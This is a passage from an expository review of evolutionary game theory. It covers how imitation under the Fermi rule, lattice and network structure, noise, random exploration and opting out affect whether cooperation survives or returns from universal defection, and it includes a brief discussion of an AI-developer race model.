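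In *Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games*, Amaral and Javarone (2017) model a population in which a fixed share α are innovators, who follow Blume's rule, and the rest are imitators, who follow the Fermi update rule. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, cooperating and defecting both give a payoff of 0 against defectors, so an innovator surrounded by defectors chooses either with probability 1/2. According to their equation for a well-mixed population, the share of cooperators in a population of defectors therefore initially grows by α/2 per unit of time. With 10% innovators, the initial growth is 5 percentage points per unit of time, which gives the imitators cooperators to copy.

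Innovators can respond to their neighbours' payoffs, as imitators do, but they do not need a neighbour who already uses the new strategy. Amaral, Wardil and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic win-stay-lose-shift strategy with dynamic aspirations in evolutionary social dilemmas*, studied players who compare their payoff with their neighbours' average and tend to switch to the other strategy if they earn less. When everyone defects in the weak prisoner's dilemma, each player earns exactly the average and switches to cooperation with probability one half.

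### Four meanings of "stuck"

People use "stuck in defection" to mean different things. In the absorption argument, it means that the population has zero probability of ever leaving full defection.

In other cases, a population can leave universal defection, but it would take too long for anyone to see it happen. In the running example, a little exploration keeps producing lone cooperators, but at β = 1 they have practically no chance of converting everyone else, so on a plot this looks much like absorption. Lowering β to 0.01 gives them a real chance, but it has no effect on a population of defectors without exploration.

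"Stuck" can also mean that cooperators die out from any mixed start. That describes how a population reaches full defection, but not whether it can leave. On Szabó and Tőke's lattice, cooperators die out once the temptation b exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, compact blocks of cooperators can spread among defectors, but a lattice that starts with no cooperators never changes.

Finally, a population may repeatedly leave full defection and still cooperate little on average. Foster and colleagues prove that in some games, under the Fermi rule or the Moran process, the long-run share of cooperators cannot exceed one half. The theorem assumes a game with two strategies in which every defector earns more than every cooperator whenever both are present, and a population that imitates and occasionally explores, with exploration favouring neither strategy.

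The proof compares such a population with a neutral one, in which payoffs have no influence. Swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" changes nothing in the neutral population, so on average half its players cooperate. Payoffs make every switch to cooperation less likely than in the neutral population and every switch to defection more likely. Neutral copying also never turns a lead in cooperators into a deficit, so the population with payoffs cannot later overtake the neutral one.

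The limit applies even to the single group with r = 6, where contributing always raises a player's own payoff. Foster and colleagues computed the long-run share of contributors for groups of two to eight players, with r as high as one and a half times the group size, and it never exceeded one half among imitators. Exploration removes the absorbing state, but it does not correct the misleading comparison between a contributor and the free-riders in her own group.

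### How recent papers word the claim

The trap has become an argument for replacing imitators with learning agents. Several papers from 2025 compare Fermi imitators with agents trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO) in a public goods game on a lattice. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which agents adjust the probabilities of their actions in response to rewards. *TUC-PPO* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that the Fermi method "cannot escape all-defectors equilibria without external intervention".

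Without exploration, a population under the Fermi rule cannot escape universal defection. *MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) states that classical rules "often fail to recover cooperation" from such a start. "Often" is too weak for pure imitation, which always fails.

Saying that the population cannot leave universal defection "without external intervention" is imprecise, because it needs a cooperator, and players who explore can produce one themselves. Outside intervention is also not always enough, since a reward for cooperators has no effect while there are none.

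The word "equilibria" can also mislead readers into thinking that incentives keep the population in place. On this lattice each player belongs to five groups of five, and a contribution returns more to the contributor than they put in when r is above 5. Below that value, full defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by switching alone. Above it, full defection is not an equilibrium, but imitators still stay there.

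When every player defects, all earn 0 and the Fermi formula returns 0.5 for every pair, but imitation changes nothing because neighbours all have the same strategy. The simulation runs normally and shows zero cooperators throughout. *PPO-ACT* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) correctly gives identical strategies as the reason, but it wrongly describes the result as "computational failures" of traditional methods.

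The flat line is also weak evidence of how well the Fermi rule sustains cooperation. In the same paper, the imitators settled at about 57% cooperation with r = 4 and cooperators on half the lattice at the start. With no cooperators at the start, the same rule at the same r must give 0%. The learners in the TUC-PPO experiments had an easier task from the all-defector start, because their randomly initialised networks made some of them cooperate straight away.

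## Do lattices and networks keep cooperation alive?

Lattices and networks can keep cooperation alive, but in the prisoner's dilemma under the Fermi rule they do so only for a narrow range of payoffs. When players interact only with their neighbours and copy only them, clustered cooperators receive most of the benefits that cooperators provide. This can prevent a mixed population from reaching universal defection, but it cannot restore cooperation once everyone defects.

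### How clusters of cooperators survive

Suppose players occupy every site of a large square grid. Each plays the weak prisoner's dilemma with its four nearest neighbours and adds up the four payoffs, with b = 1.02 and noise K = 0.4 (β = 2.5). In a well-mixed population, cooperators would die out at any b above 1.

Every player has four neighbours, so when a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, the draw is equally likely to make either one the focal player. The odds that a change between them adds a cooperator rather than a defector are therefore exp((cooperator's payoff − defector's payoff)/K). This is the same ratio as in a well-mixed population, but the payoffs now depend on the strategies of each player's neighbours.

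| Cooperators, surrounded by defectors | Each cooperator earns | Each adjacent defector earns | Odds of gaining rather than losing a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alone | 0 | 1.02 | 1 to 13 |
| A pair | 1 | 1.02 | 0.95 to 1 |
| A two-by-two block | 2 | 1.02 | 12 to 1 |
| A straight border between two large areas | 3 | 1.02 | 141 to 1 |

A defector who looks at a cooperator copies her with probability 0.07 if she is alone and 0.99 if she is on a straight border. Lone cooperators therefore vanish, pairs have close to even odds, and compact blocks grow.

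But as cooperators spread, they break up the straight border that let them spread. A defector who switches to cooperation across a straight border has only one cooperating neighbour, the one behind her, so she earns 1. The defectors on either side of her now have two cooperating neighbours each and earn 2.04. If she compares herself with one of them, the odds are 13 to 1 that she goes back to defecting. If one of them compares himself with the border cooperator behind him, who earns 3, the odds are 11 to 1 that he switches to cooperation. The border therefore advances in some places and retreats in others.

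Defectors have a similar problem. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4.08 while its neighbours earn 3, so they tend to copy it. Once one does, the two defectors earn only 3.06 each, and their advantage almost disappears. Szabó and Tőke saw this in their simulations, where small groups of defectors wander through a cooperating population, sometimes merging, splitting or dying out.

Leivas, Fernandes and Vainstein (2024), in *Anomalous behavior of Replicator dynamics for the Prisoner's Dilemma on diluted lattices*, measured how the size of an isolated population affects which strategy survives. They left some sites of a square grid empty, which split the population into islands that evolved under the Fermi rule with K = 0.1. At b = 1.01, defectors eliminated cooperators on 66% of the islands with 3 to 100 players, while cooperators eliminated defectors on 98% of the isolated islands with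 more than 100. At b = 1.06, cooperators eliminated defectors on only 26% of the large islands, defectors eliminated cooperators on 43%, and both strategies survived on the rest. A small island has few groups of cooperators and is likely to lose them in the first rounds, when the random starting pattern leaves most of them exposed to defectors.

Clustering can sustain cooperation only in two or more dimensions. On a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, the cooperator at the edge of a cluster earns 1 and the defector next to her earns at least b, so clusters shrink at any b above 1.

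### How much temptation a lattice can withstand

On a straight border, the cooperator earns more than the defector as long as b is below 3. The limit for cooperation to survive is far lower because borders are ragged. *Cooperation and competition between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2021) reports that cooperators on the square lattice die out once b reaches 1.0655 at K = 0.5, so they survive only if defecting against a cooperator earns at most 6.5% more than cooperating with her.

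Szabó and Tőke's original 1998 thresholds are much higher because their players also play against themselves, a convention they took from Nowak and May. Cooperators die out above b = 1.8472 at K = 0.1 and above b = 1.6644 at K = 0.5. Playing against oneself pays a cooperator 1 and a defector 0, so even a lone cooperator earns 1. At K = 0.5, this raises the excess temptation (b − 1) that cooperators can survive from 0.07 to 0.66. It also lets cooperators eliminate defectors when b is below 1.2687. Thresholds for the square lattice are therefore comparable only if the models agree on whether players play against themselves.

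Cooperators also survive more easily in the weak prisoner's dilemma than in the donation game, where a cooperator pays c even when its partner defects. Hauert and Szabó (2025), in *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices*, set the benefit to 1, varied the cost, and found that cooperators die out at K = 0.1 once the cost exceeds 0.0211. The benefit must therefore be at least 47 times the cost for cooperators to survive, but in the running example it is only twice the cost.

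Hauert and Szabó also looked at negative costs, where cooperating pays the cooperator directly and nobody has a reason to defect. Defectors still survive on the lattice until the bonus for cooperating reaches about 0.069 per game. With a bonus of 0.04, a lone defector among cooperators earns 4 and gives up 0.16 by defecting, but each of his neighbours loses a donation and earns only 3.16. The neighbours copy him because his payoff is higher. Local copying therefore protects spiteful behaviour in this narrow range of payoffs, as it protects generous behaviour in another narrow range.

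In the public goods game on the square lattice, each player belongs to five groups, one centred on herself and one on each of her four neighbours. On a straight border, a contributor's five groups contain 18 contributions, so she receives 18r/5 and contributes 5. The free-rider facing her receives 7r/5 and contributes nothing. The contributor earns more when r is above 2.27, whereas the threshold is about 5 in a large well-mixed population. Ragged borders again raise the actual threshold. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) gives 3.74 as the lowest r at which contributors survive and 5.49 as the value above which they eliminate free-riders. Imitators in the PPO-ACT experiments reached 57% cooperation at r = 4, which lies between these values, where the two strategies coexist.

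Lattices help cooperation because neighbourhoods are stable, not because groups are small. *Cooperation in regular lattices* (2022) keeps groups at a fixed size G but draws each player's partners afresh from the whole population at every time step. Clusters then cannot form, and cooperators survive only when r exceeds G, as in a well-mixed population.

Raising r does not always help cooperation on a lattice. Szolnoki and Chen let players copy not only whether to cooperate but also whether to play in pairs or in groups. With the pair game's temptation set to 1.03, cooperators survived at low r. When r rose past about 3.9, the whole population ended up defecting, and cooperation returned only at much higher values. At the values in between, cooperators who play in groups earn enough to crowd out cooperators who play in pairs, but not enough to then withstand the defectors in their own groups.

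### What happens at the threshold

As b approaches the threshold from below, cooperators become rarer until none are left. Just below the threshold, they live in scattered colonies surrounded by defectors. A colony can drift, grow, split, merge or disappear, and once the last one is gone, cooperators cannot return.

Physicists know this kind of extinction from a model called directed percolation, in which water seeps down through porous rock whose channels are each open or blocked at random. If too few channels are open, every trickle eventually reaches a dead end. If enough are open, some water always gets through. Depth in the rock corresponds to time in the lattice game, and trickles correspond to colonies of cooperators. Near its threshold, the game behaves in the same way as this model, and so does an epidemic that spreads only by contact. In all three, something spreads locally, can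 die out locally, and cannot reappear from nothing.

In two-dimensional systems of this kind, the surviving share shrinks in proportion to (distance from the threshold)^0.58, whatever the details of the model. Szabó and Tőke measured exponents of 0.56 and 0.59 at their two noise levels, and Hauert and Szabó found that 0.58 also fit their data for the donation game. Close to the threshold, halving the remaining distance cuts the share of cooperators by a third. The curve therefore steepens as it approaches zero, so a small increase in temptation that made little difference at low b can wipe out cooperation near the threshold. The exponent does not predict where the threshold lies, which depends on the game, the lattice and K.

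Strictly speaking, these thresholds exist only on an infinite lattice. A finite lattice of imitators eventually ends in full cooperation or full defection, by the same absorption argument that applies to a well-mixed population. Hauert and Szabó acknowledge this but explain that simulations can ignore it because the population can spend an exceedingly long time in a mixture of cooperators and defectors before it is absorbed. A reported cooperation level on a lattice is the average over that long period, taken from runs in which neither strategy has died out.

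How long the mixture lasts depends on the size of the lattice and the distance from the threshold. If cooperators make up 5% of a 10 × 10 lattice, there are only five of them, and a few unlucky updates can eliminate them all. On a 1,000 × 1,000 lattice, the same share is 50,000 cooperators spread over many separate colonies. Near the threshold, Hauert and Szabó needed lattices with more than 1,000 sites per side and over a million rounds of updating to get reliable averages. A small simulation can therefore show cooperation collapsing at a value of b where it would survive on a large lattice.

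### Why a little noise helps on some lattices

In a well-mixed donation game, lowering K only makes defectors take over faster. On a square lattice, cooperation survives best at an intermediate K. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (2005), measured the critical b in the weak prisoner's dilemma without self-play across a wide range of K. The critical b peaks at about K = 0.32 and falls towards 1 as K goes to zero or grows without limit. Hauert and Szabó find the same pattern in the donation game, with cooperation doing best at about K = 0.3.

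High noise is the easier case, since clusters lose their advantage once payoffs stop mattering.

At zero noise, a block of cooperators can break up because it grows. Players copy anyone they look at who earns more, however small the difference. Suppose a two-by-two block of cooperators, each earning 2, sits in an area of defectors, who earn b if they touch the block. One defector then joins the block. The defector who touches both this recruit and an original member of the block now earns 2b. That member still earns 2, so if she looks at him, she defects.

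With K = 0.4 and b = 1.02, the same defector earns only 0.04 more than the block member, who is therefore only 1.1 times as likely to copy him as he is to copy the block member. The defector who first joined the block faced a gap of 0.98, which gives odds of about 12 to 1 in favour of cooperation. On this lattice, many of the payoff gaps that favour defectors at low b are small multiples of b − 1, while many of those that favour cooperators are close to 1 or 2. Moderate noise therefore makes imitation nearly random where the gap is small, but players still mostly copy the higher earner where it is large.

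The Kagome lattice is a pattern of triangles joined at their corners, with hexagonal gaps between them. Each site has four neighbours, as on the square lattice. On the Kagome lattice, the critical b is 3/2 at zero noise and falls steadily as K rises, so noise does not help cooperation there.

A short calculation gives the same 3/2. Start with one triangle of cooperators, each earning 2, among defectors. Each cooperator also belongs to a second triangle with two defectors, who each earn b from her. Since b is less than 2, one of them copies her when he compares payoffs with her, and she then earns 3. The last defector in that triangle now has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b, so he also copies her if 2b is less than 3, which means b is less than 3/2. The recruit may compare payoffs with the last defector first and return to defecting, but the original cooperator earns more than both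 of them throughout, so she can recruit one of them again. On the square lattice, the recruit's new neighbour can earn more than a member of the cooperating block. Here that neighbour is always next to the original cooperator, who earns 3.

Triangles alone do not keep cooperation alive at zero noise. Szabó and colleagues tested a lattice made of tightly linked groups of four, in which each player has one link to another group. This lattice has more triangles per player than the Kagome lattice, but the triangles stay inside their groups, and its thresholds were very close to those of the square lattice. The researchers conjectured that cooperation survives at zero noise when overlapping triangles form a connected web across the whole population. Results on several other lattices supported this, except for an essentially one-dimensional chain. The conjecture rests on simulations and approximations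 rather than a proof.

Group games can make a lattice without overlapping triangles behave as though it had them. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, compared groups of two with groups of five on the square lattice. In groups of two, cooperators do best at an intermediate noise level, and at both extremes they need a multiplication factor r of at least 2, the size of the group. In groups of five, the r they need falls steadily as noise goes to zero, because two players who are not neighbours but border the same third player now meet in that player's group. The triangular lattice already has overlapping triangles, and neither group size produces an optimal noise level there.

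Whether noise helps cooperation therefore depends on the lattice and group size. The usual choices of K, 0.1 and 0.5, may be near the best value in one model and far from it in another.

### Why weak-selection theory gives a different answer

Ohtsuki, Nowak and colleagues (2006) studied the donation game under weak selection on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. They found that pairwise comparison, the process the Fermi rule defines, does not favour cooperation at any ratio of benefit to cost. This seems to contradict the simulations, in which lattices sustain cooperators.

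The theoretical result arises because, when payoffs hardly matter, strategies are distributed almost as they would be under neutral drift, where neighbours resemble each other only because they have copied each other. When a cooperator and a defector are neighbours in a large network of this kind, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among her other neighbours than the defector has among his. That brings her one extra benefit b, but the defector receives b from her and gives nothing back, so the two benefits cancel. She also pays a cost c for each of her k neighbours, so she earns kc less than he does, however large b is.

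Roca and colleagues restate the theory as a correction to the payoffs, so that the network behaves like a well-mixed population playing a slightly different game. For the running example with four neighbours, the correction lowers a cooperator's payoff against a defector from −1 to −2 and raises a defector's payoff against a cooperator from 2 to 3. Defecting then earns 2 more than cooperating, instead of 1 more. Under weak selection, cooperators therefore do worse on the network than in a well-mixed population.

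Strong selection breaks the cancellation because it changes how cooperators are arranged. Isolated cooperators disappear quickly, so the survivors live in more compact groups than drift would produce. On a straight border in a four-neighbour lattice, a cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b − 4c, while the defector facing her has only her as a cooperating neighbour and earns b. She earns more than he does if b is more than 2c. Simulations show that this estimate is too optimistic, but cooperators can still survive under a narrow range of conditions.

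The two results also apply to different ranges of K. Hauert and Szabó find that the highest cost at which cooperators survive on the square lattice shrinks to zero as K grows, as the weak-selection theory implies. The two results also use different criteria for success. In the theory, selection must raise a newcomer's chance of taking over above its value under neutral drift. In the simulations, cooperators usually start on half the sites, and the criterion is whether any are left later. Cooperators can therefore persist in a simulation even when selection does not raise a newcomer's chance of taking over above that neutral value.

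The update rule also affects whether a network favours cooperation. Ohtsuki, Nowak and colleagues considered another process, in which a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site in proportion to their fitness. Under weak selection, that process favours cooperation when b/c exceeds k. The competitors are two steps apart, so a defector competing with a cooperator for the site is usually not a neighbour who receives her donations. The b/c > k condition does not carry over to the Fermi rule.

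### Networks with hubs

In most real networks, some people have far more contacts than others. In a scale-free network, a common model of this, most players have a few links and a few hubs have a great many. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* notes that such networks greatly help cooperation survive under strong selection.

The usual explanation starts with the high payoffs of hubs. Suppose payoffs are summed in the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.5, and a hub has 50 neighbours, 20 of whom cooperate. If the hub cooperates, she earns 20, while a neighbour with two links can earn at most 3. At β = 1, that neighbour is practically certain to copy her if he compares payoffs with her, and she is practically certain not to copy him. She earns more as her neighbours start to cooperate. A defecting hub earns 30 at first, but his payoff falls as his cooperating neighbours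 copy him, and he may then copy a cooperating hub he is linked to.

Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the Fermi rule and several alternatives on a range of networks, including two built from records of email and encryption users. Their players copy one another's probability of cooperating. In the weak prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 1.5 and little noise, the Fermi rule raised cooperation above its starting level of one half on scale-free networks, and some cooperation also survived on lattices and random networks. When cooperators lost 0.5 to each defector, most populations ended in full defection, and only small pockets of cooperation remained around hubs. Mistakes in copying made these pockets less stable, because a hub that accidentally copies a poorer neighbour can then be copied by its other neighbours.

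Roca and colleagues are more sceptical about hubs. They find that unequal networks reliably help cooperation in snowdrift games, where a cooperator gets a positive payoff even against a defector, so more neighbours always mean a higher total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit is small and depends heavily on the update rule.

Much of it also depends on whether the model sums or averages each player's payoffs over its games. With averaging, the cooperating hub in the example earns 0.4. A defector with two neighbours, the hub and another defector, earns 0.75, so the hub now tends to copy the defector. A modeller who averages payoffs assumes in effect that extra contacts bring no extra influence, while one who sums them assumes that a person with 50 mediocre relationships is more likely to be imitated than a person with two good ones.

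When payoffs are summed over games, adding a constant to every payoff leaves the Fermi rule's imitation probabilities unchanged only if everyone plays the same number of games. On a network with hubs, adding 2 to every payoff gives a player with 50 neighbours an extra 100 and a player with two neighbours an extra 4. Two versions of the same prisoner's dilemma, with the same gaps between their payoffs, can therefore produce different amounts of cooperation, so on such networks the choice of zero point needs as much justification as the choice of β.

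In a model of competition between AI developers, the effect of a network depended on its structure and on how payoffs were counted. In *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022), developers copy one another under the Fermi rule with β = 1. Each either follows safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them and risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Square lattices gave almost the same results as a well-mixed population. On scale-free networks with summed payoffs, unsafe development became much rarer in the conditions where safety was best for everyone but unsafe developers would otherwise win. Dividing payoffs by the number of neighbours nearly eliminated this improvement. In long races, a single developer who always plays safe, placed at the largest hub in a network of 1,000, usually brought the entire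 population to safety, even when the risk was so low that this left the population worse off. In short races, the prize makes payoffs differ by tens of units per round, so with β = 1 players almost always copy whoever earns more. The model gives a reason to look at how developers are connected, but its results would be hard to apply without knowing whether having more competitors makes a firm more likely to be imitated.

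In 2026, *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* added surveillance to a Fermi-rule model of the weak prisoner's dilemma on networks of 1,000 players. Cooperators can become vigilant, and the more vigilant players there are near a cooperator, the less a defector gains by exploiting her. On sparse random networks, extending vigilance from direct neighbours to neighbours of neighbours raises the critical temptation by about 36%, and extending it to four steps raises it by more than 50%. But each extra step also adds to the total pressure, and rescaling the weights to keep that total fixed almost eliminated the effect of distance. A longer reach therefore helps mainly by adding pressure.

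### How much depends on the copying rule

In Nowak and May's lattice simulations, which started this line of research, everyone copied the best earner nearby. Roca and colleagues show that this choice of rule accounts for much of the apparent power of lattices to sustain cooperation. In their simulations on lattices with eight neighbours, copying the best earner sustained cooperation across a wide range of prisoner's dilemmas, while proportional imitation raised cooperation only slightly above its level in a well-mixed population.

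One group had reported that lattices promote cooperation in snowdrift-type games and another that they suppress it, but the two had used different update rules. Roca and colleagues resolved the disagreement by applying the same rule to the prisoner's dilemma and to snowdrift. Lattices affected both games similarly, promoting cooperation at low temptation and inhibiting it at high temptation. The switch came at a temptation of about 1.7 when players copied the best earner and about 1.15 under proportional imitation.

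The Fermi rule at β = 10 gave results close to those of proportional imitation. As β fell to 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the lattice and the scale-free network both had less and less effect. Networks are therefore not a general remedy for defection under the Fermi rule. Among these games, their effect is most dependable in the stag hunt, where a cluster with a high enough share of cooperators can convert its neighbors.

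Leivas and colleagues compared the Fermi rule with proportional imitation, two rules that agree in most settings, on their partly empty grids. Under the Fermi rule at high temptation, cooperation peaked when about 59% of the sites were occupied, roughly the density at which the islands join into one connected population. Under proportional imitation, which has no copying mistakes, it peaked at about 85%, because certain patterns of empty sites and defectors lock some players in place permanently. When they switched to the Fermi rule for only 0.5% to 10% of the run and then back, the frozen patterns at densities below the 85% peak broke up and did not return.

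Separating whom players meet from whom they copy also changes the outcome. Hauert and Szabó let players on a square lattice play with their four nearest neighbours but copy only from the four diagonal ones. This divides the grid like a chessboard, with players on each colour copying only their own colour and playing only against the other. At K = 0.5, cooperators survived up to a cost of about 0.041. Below a cost of about 0.007, the symmetry between the colours broke down spontaneously, so that one colour cooperated more and the other benefited partly from its donations. Below 0.002, the population usually ended with full cooperation on one colour and full defection on the other. Imitation on an ordinary lattice cannot produce this permanent split.

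## Does occasional random exploration bring cooperation back?

Exploration keeps universal defection from being permanent, but it restores little cooperation in a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma unless selection is very weak. If the focal player explores with probability μ and picks cooperation or defection at random, a cooperator appears in a population of defectors about once every 2/μ steps. Imitation then determines whether cooperation spreads, and it favors defection.

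### The rare-exploration limit

If exploration is rare enough, a strategy introduced by one explorer, such as cooperation among defectors, either dies out or spreads to everyone before anyone explores again. The population therefore spends nearly all its time in uniform states and occasionally jumps from one to another.

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) proved this in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* for any process in which uniform states are absorbing and the population eventually leaves every mixed state for good, as it does under the Fermi rule at finite β. As μ goes to zero, the share of time spent in uniform states approaches 100%, and the rates of jumping between them determine how that time is divided. The rate of jumping from "everyone plays A" to "everyone plays B" is the chance that a single B-player appears, multiplied by the fixation probability of B among A-players. States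 with three or more strategies take up so little time that the dynamics there don't affect this division. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, gave another proof that extends the result to a wider class of imitation processes.

With only cooperation and defection, the calculation takes two lines. Over a long period, the population must jump from full defection to full cooperation as often as it jumps back. If explorers pick either strategy with equal probability, then

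(time in full cooperation) × ρ_D = (time in full defection) × ρ_C

share of time in full cooperation = ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D) = 1/(1 + ρ_D/ρ_C)

Here ρ_C and ρ_D are the fixation probabilities of a lone cooperator and a lone defector. In the running example (N = 100, b = 2, c = 1), ρ_D/ρ_C is exp(101β). On average, 1/ρ_C lone cooperators must appear before one takes over.

| β | Lone cooperators before one takes over | Lone defectors before one takes over | Share of time in full cooperation |
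|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.01 | about 170 | about 63 | 27% |
| 0.1 | about 250,000 | about 10 | 0.004% |
| 1 | about 10⁴⁴ | 1.6 | about 10⁻⁴²% |

Suppose each player revises its strategy once a day and explores once in 10,000 revisions. A lone cooperator then appears among the defectors every 200 days on average. At β = 0.01, the population takes about 95 years to reach full cooperation. At β = 0.1, it takes about 137,000 years, and full cooperation then lasts less than six years before defection takes over.

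Exploring ten times as often would cut both the wait for full cooperation and the time it lasts to a tenth, so the long-run share of time spent in full cooperation would stay the same. In this limit, μ sets how often the population moves between the two states, while β and the payoffs set what share of its time it spends in each.

A population can take a very long time to leave full defection and still cooperate most of the time in the long run. For a population of 100 playing the stag hunt from the section on selection intensity (R = 5, T = 2, P = 1, S = 0), ρ_D/ρ_C is exp(−96β), so cooperation is the more common state at every positive β. At β = 0.1, the population needs about 140 lone cooperators to leave full defection, which takes 76 years at the same rates, and its long-run share of cooperation is above 99.9%. At β = 1, the long-run share is even closer to 100%, but leaving full defection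 takes about six million lone cooperators, or more than three million years, so anyone who starts the population there will see only defection.

### Explorers who prefer one strategy

The equal split between the two strategies matters here because a single explorer can be enough to tip a uniform population, so the relative frequency of different kinds of exploration still affects the result in the limit. Fudenberg and Imhof point out that this frequency dropped out in the limit in earlier models where a single explorer could never tip the population.

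If explorers in the running example choose cooperation three times in four, the population spends 52% of its time in full cooperation at β = 0.01, up from 27%. At β = 0.1, the same bias raises the share only from 0.004% to 0.012%. Explorers would have to choose cooperation more than 24,000 times as often as defection to raise it to 50%.

Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with three strategies under the Moran process, each of which is the best reply to itself. With equal exploration rates, a population of 10 spends 6% of its time playing the second strategy. When players of that strategy explore only a hundredth as often as the others, its share rises to 87%. In a population of 50, the same change raises that share only from about zero to 0.4%, because selection in the larger population outweighs the difference in exploration rates.

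According to *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), García and Traulsen argue that exploring all strategies at equal rates is rarely justified, because some strategies are more likely than others to arise from the one already in use.

### How rare is rare enough?

*How small are small mutation rates?* (2012) gives upper bounds on μ for the jump picture to be accurate. In most two-strategy games, any μ below 1/(N ln N) is small enough, which means below 0.0022 for a population of 100. In coexistence games such as snowdrift, μ must be below exp(−N)/√N, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ for the same population. A snowdrift population stays near its mixture of cooperators and defectors for so long that, at any realistic μ, someone explores again well before it becomes uniform. The fixation probabilities are then almost useless for predicting how much cooperation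 an observer would see.

When exploration is frequent, an equation for a large population is more useful. It combines the copying term from the section on selection intensity with a pull towards one half:

dx/dt = (1 − μ) × x(1 − x) × tanh(β(π_C − π_D)/2) + μ(1/2 − x)

Here x is the share of cooperators, and each player revises once per unit of time on average. In the donation game with c = 1, where the payoff gap is −1, the share settles at these levels:

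| Exploration rate μ | Cooperators at β = 0.1 | Cooperators at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 39% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

Cooperation rises with exploration because some explorers choose to cooperate, replacing cooperators lost to imitation. Imitation itself still favors defection. At β = 1, a cooperator is more than twice as likely to copy a defector as a defector is to copy a cooperator, at every exploration rate in the table. At μ = 1, nobody copies anyone and players choose at random, so half of them cooperate.

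### A ceiling of one half

The donation game stays at or below 50% in both tables, as the one-half ceiling proved by Foster and colleagues requires. Their theorem allows players to differ in how much they contribute and in their payoffs, and holds at any population size or exploration rate. Besides the assumptions already given (two actions, every defector out-earning every cooperator whenever both are present, and exploration that favours neither action), it sets two conditions on the copying rule:

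1. A player's chance of switching depends only on payoffs in the current state. It rises with the payoffs of those who already use the other action, and never rises with anyone else's. The rule has no built-in preference for either action.
2. If all payoffs were equal, having more cooperators now would never lead to fewer cooperators after the next step.

The Fermi rule and the Moran process satisfy both. A rule that made players prefer the rarer action would break the second, because more cooperators would then push players towards defection.

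The assumption about payoffs compares different players in the same state, not the payoffs one player would get from contributing or free-riding. The ceiling therefore holds even when r exceeds the group size and contributing always raises a player's own payoff. When everyone shares one pot, the pot cancels out of every payoff comparison, so the Fermi rule treats a group of eight with r = 12 the same as one with r = 2. This remains true if players contribute different amounts, because a contributor earns less than a free-rider by whatever she put in.

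Foster and colleagues calculated the share of cooperators among imitators for 28,000 combinations of settings under the Fermi rule: seven group sizes, ten values of r, ten contribution levels, four exploration rates from 0.001 to 0.1, and ten values of β from 0 to 2. The highest share at every group size was exactly one half, which occurs when β = 0. The Moran process gave the same result for another 28,000 combinations. Because r makes no difference under the Fermi rule, its 28,000 combinations amount to 2,800 distinct cases. A theorem already proves the limit of one half, so the sweep mainly checks the calculations, but it also shows that cooperation under the Fermi rule was well below one half in most settings. Simulations with up to 100 players also stayed below one half.

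One half is therefore an upper limit and a poor prediction of how much cooperation occurs. In the running example at β = 0.1, rare exploration produces 0.004% cooperation, less than a ten-thousandth of that limit.

### Populations that can exceed it

The ceiling disappears if cooperators can out-earn defectors, which is possible without changing the public goods game itself. When a group of five makes up the whole population, with r = 6, β = 0.1 and rare exploration, it spends about 40% of its time in full cooperation. If 100 players form random groups of five instead, with the same r and β, cooperators earn 0.15 more than defectors on average, whatever the mix, and the population spends about 82% of its time in full cooperation.

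On a lattice, clusters have a similar effect. A cooperator on a straight border can earn more than the defector facing her, so the theorem does not apply. The lattice imitators in the PPO-ACT experiments settled above one half without exploring. Even so, many lattice populations end in full defection.

Each explorer also does more to bring cooperation back on a lattice. A lone cooperator rarely gains a cooperating neighbour, but once she does, further copying becomes more likely, so a few lucky copies can start a cluster that keeps growing. In a well-mixed population, cooperation has to spread to nearly everyone against the same disadvantage at every step.

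But frequent exploration can harm cooperation that is already established on a network. *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions* (2025) adds exploration to a model in which players have reputations and the game they play can change. Cooperation survives in many settings, but in others it collapses at high exploration rates because defectors keep appearing inside clusters of cooperators. A defector in the middle of a cluster has only cooperators as neighbors and earns more than any of them, which can break up the clusters on which cooperation depends. In a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, more exploration always brings cooperation closer to one half.

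### The option to opt out

A third strategy, staying out of the game, can lead a population out of defection even when everybody meets everybody. In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) let players decline to take part in a public goods game and live on a small, safe income instead. In their main example, 100 players form random groups of five. Those who join either contribute 1 or free-ride, and the contributions are multiplied by r = 3 and shared among those who joined. Those who stay out earn 1, which is more than the 0 that everyone earns if all free-ride and less than the 2 that everyone earns if all contribute. A player who joins and finds no partners also earns 1.

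This creates a cycle:

1. Everyone free-rides and earns 0. An explorer who opts out earns 1, so others copy her.
2. Almost everyone has opted out. A lone cooperator finds no partners and earns the safe income, like everyone else, so she loses nothing by being willing to contribute. If somebody copies her by chance, the two cooperators sometimes meet and earn 2 each, and their strategy spreads.
3. Almost everyone contributes. A lone free-rider earns more than the contributors, his strategy spreads, and the population returns to universal free-riding.

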